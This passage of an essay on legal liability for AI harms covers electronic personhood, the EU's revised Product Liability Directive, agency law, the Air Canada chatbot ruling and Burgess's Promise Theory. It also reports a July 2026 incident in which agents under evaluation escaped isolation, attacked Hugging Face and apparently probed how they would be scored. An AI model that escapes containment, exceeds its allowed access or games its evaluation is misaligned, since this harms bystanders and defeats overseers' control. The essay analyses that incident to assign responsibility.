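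Electronic personality comes closest to treating the machine as a partner, but a legal person doesn't have to be a moral agent. In maritime law, a claimant can sue a ship and have a court seize it, which is useful if the owner is hiding abroad. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) similarly recommends finding ways to hold an AI agent itself accountable when it causes harm and has no identifiable owner. But a robot can pay only with money that somebody gave it. If a company could make its riskiest machine a legal person and give it almost no money, victims would be worse off than before.

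The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that firms place on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to put it into national law. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology is too complicated for her to prove the defect or the causal link, a court may presume it.

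The directive addresses Matthias's argument almost directly. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, and according to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Manufacturers also stay liable for defects that come from their own software updates. But foresight still matters in one defence. Unless national law removes it, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

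If the physician's clinic buys its booking system in 2027, a patient harmed because it booked an appointment too late could therefore claim against the supplier without finding out who made the mistake. He would still have to show that the system was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and one wrong date among many thousands might not be enough.

Other lawyers would borrow from the law of agency. An employer usually has to pay for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, even if she chose and supervised them well. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin apply this idea to AI in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that because AI programs have no human-like intentions, the law should judge the programs' conduct by outward standards of reasonable behaviour and hold the people and companies behind them to those standards.

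This approach suits contracts well. When Sebastian Heyneman's agent promised 24,000 Swiss francs in Davos, a court could ask, as it would with a human representative, whether the other side had good reason to think Heyneman had authorised the deal. The approach suits other harms less well, because the law makes an exception for employees who leave their duties to pursue something of their own. If a delivery driver uses the van to rob a shop, his employer often doesn't have to pay, but the victim can sue the driver. A machine can't pay, so applying the exception to machines would leave victims without compensation, which is the problem the approach was meant to solve. A sensible version would drop the exception for machines.

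A chatbot on Air Canada's website gave Jake Moffatt wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. When he took his claim to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. In its 2024 decision, the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay. The case involved less than a thousand dollars, but it shows how a company could try to avoid liability by calling its software an independent agent.

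Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, proposes tracing responsibility with Promise Theory, his account of how independent agents cooperate. Its basic rule is that an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour. He infers that whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it, as a catcher decides whether to catch a ball. In his account, a language model suggests an action, the program that runs the model determines whether the action is carried out, and the program's owner is ultimately responsible for it. This helps to find where a harmful decision entered a chain of software. But Burgess also gives the end user "final responsibility" for using the chain, and he doesn't explain how to choose between owner and user when they are different people.

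### The attack on Hugging Face

Burgess was responding to reports of AI agents that had escaped containment. In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was evaluating in July 2026 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the research organisation METR, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, although they were supposed to be isolated. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation would score them.

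OpenAI accepted that the agents were its own and took on the job of containing them. It also paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). In doing so, it accepted responsibility for the cause and for preventing a repetition. It also came close to what Kiener means by answering for a harm, since it published an explanation that others could examine. But a company can do all this without accepting blame or a duty to compensate anyone.

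The second premise of the gap argument only partly fits the attack. Probably nobody could have predicted that these agents would attack this company that week. But the evaluation tested their skill at breaking into computer systems, and anyone who runs such a test can foresee the danger if the agents get out. The blame therefore depends on how carefully OpenAI built and checked the isolation, and on how quickly it could have noticed the failure. These are questions about people, like the ones Nyholm and Köhler would ask.

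In some ways this case was easier than the clinic's. OpenAI had built the agents, owned them and was running them, so it couldn't pass responsibility to a customer or a supplier. It is harder to assign responsibility within the company, which is a problem of many hands, as with the ferry. Different people presumably designed, approved and watched the test, and outsiders can't easily see who knew what.

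The agents failed Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven's tracking condition, because their behaviour didn't respond to the reasons of the people who ran the test, who wanted to measure a skill and not to harm a bystander. The tracing condition was met in part, since the attack could be traced at least as far as the company, but only after it was over. By the standard of meaningful human control, OpenAI didn't control the agents during the attack, even though people later learned whose they were.

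The victim's position would depend on which legal description applied. The new directive wouldn't help Hugging Face, because it compensates only individuals and covers only products on the market, and these agents were being tested. Under the law of agency, OpenAI might argue that the agents had strayed from their task, like the driver who robs a shop. It couldn't argue this if the agents were tools, because a tool can't pursue a task of its own. Burgess's rule about receivers would be perverse if it made Hugging Face responsible for "accepting" the attack, so responsibility here has to rest entirely on his principle that owners answer for their agents.

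Criminal law is harder to apply, because many crimes require a guilty mind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* warns that an agent may commit a crime for which no one is responsible, since its developer couldn't predict it and its user didn't intend it. An attack that no person wanted might be such a crime. But some offences require only recklessness, which depends partly on what a person already knew. A developer who runs a similar test today has read about what happened in July, and will find it much harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the result.
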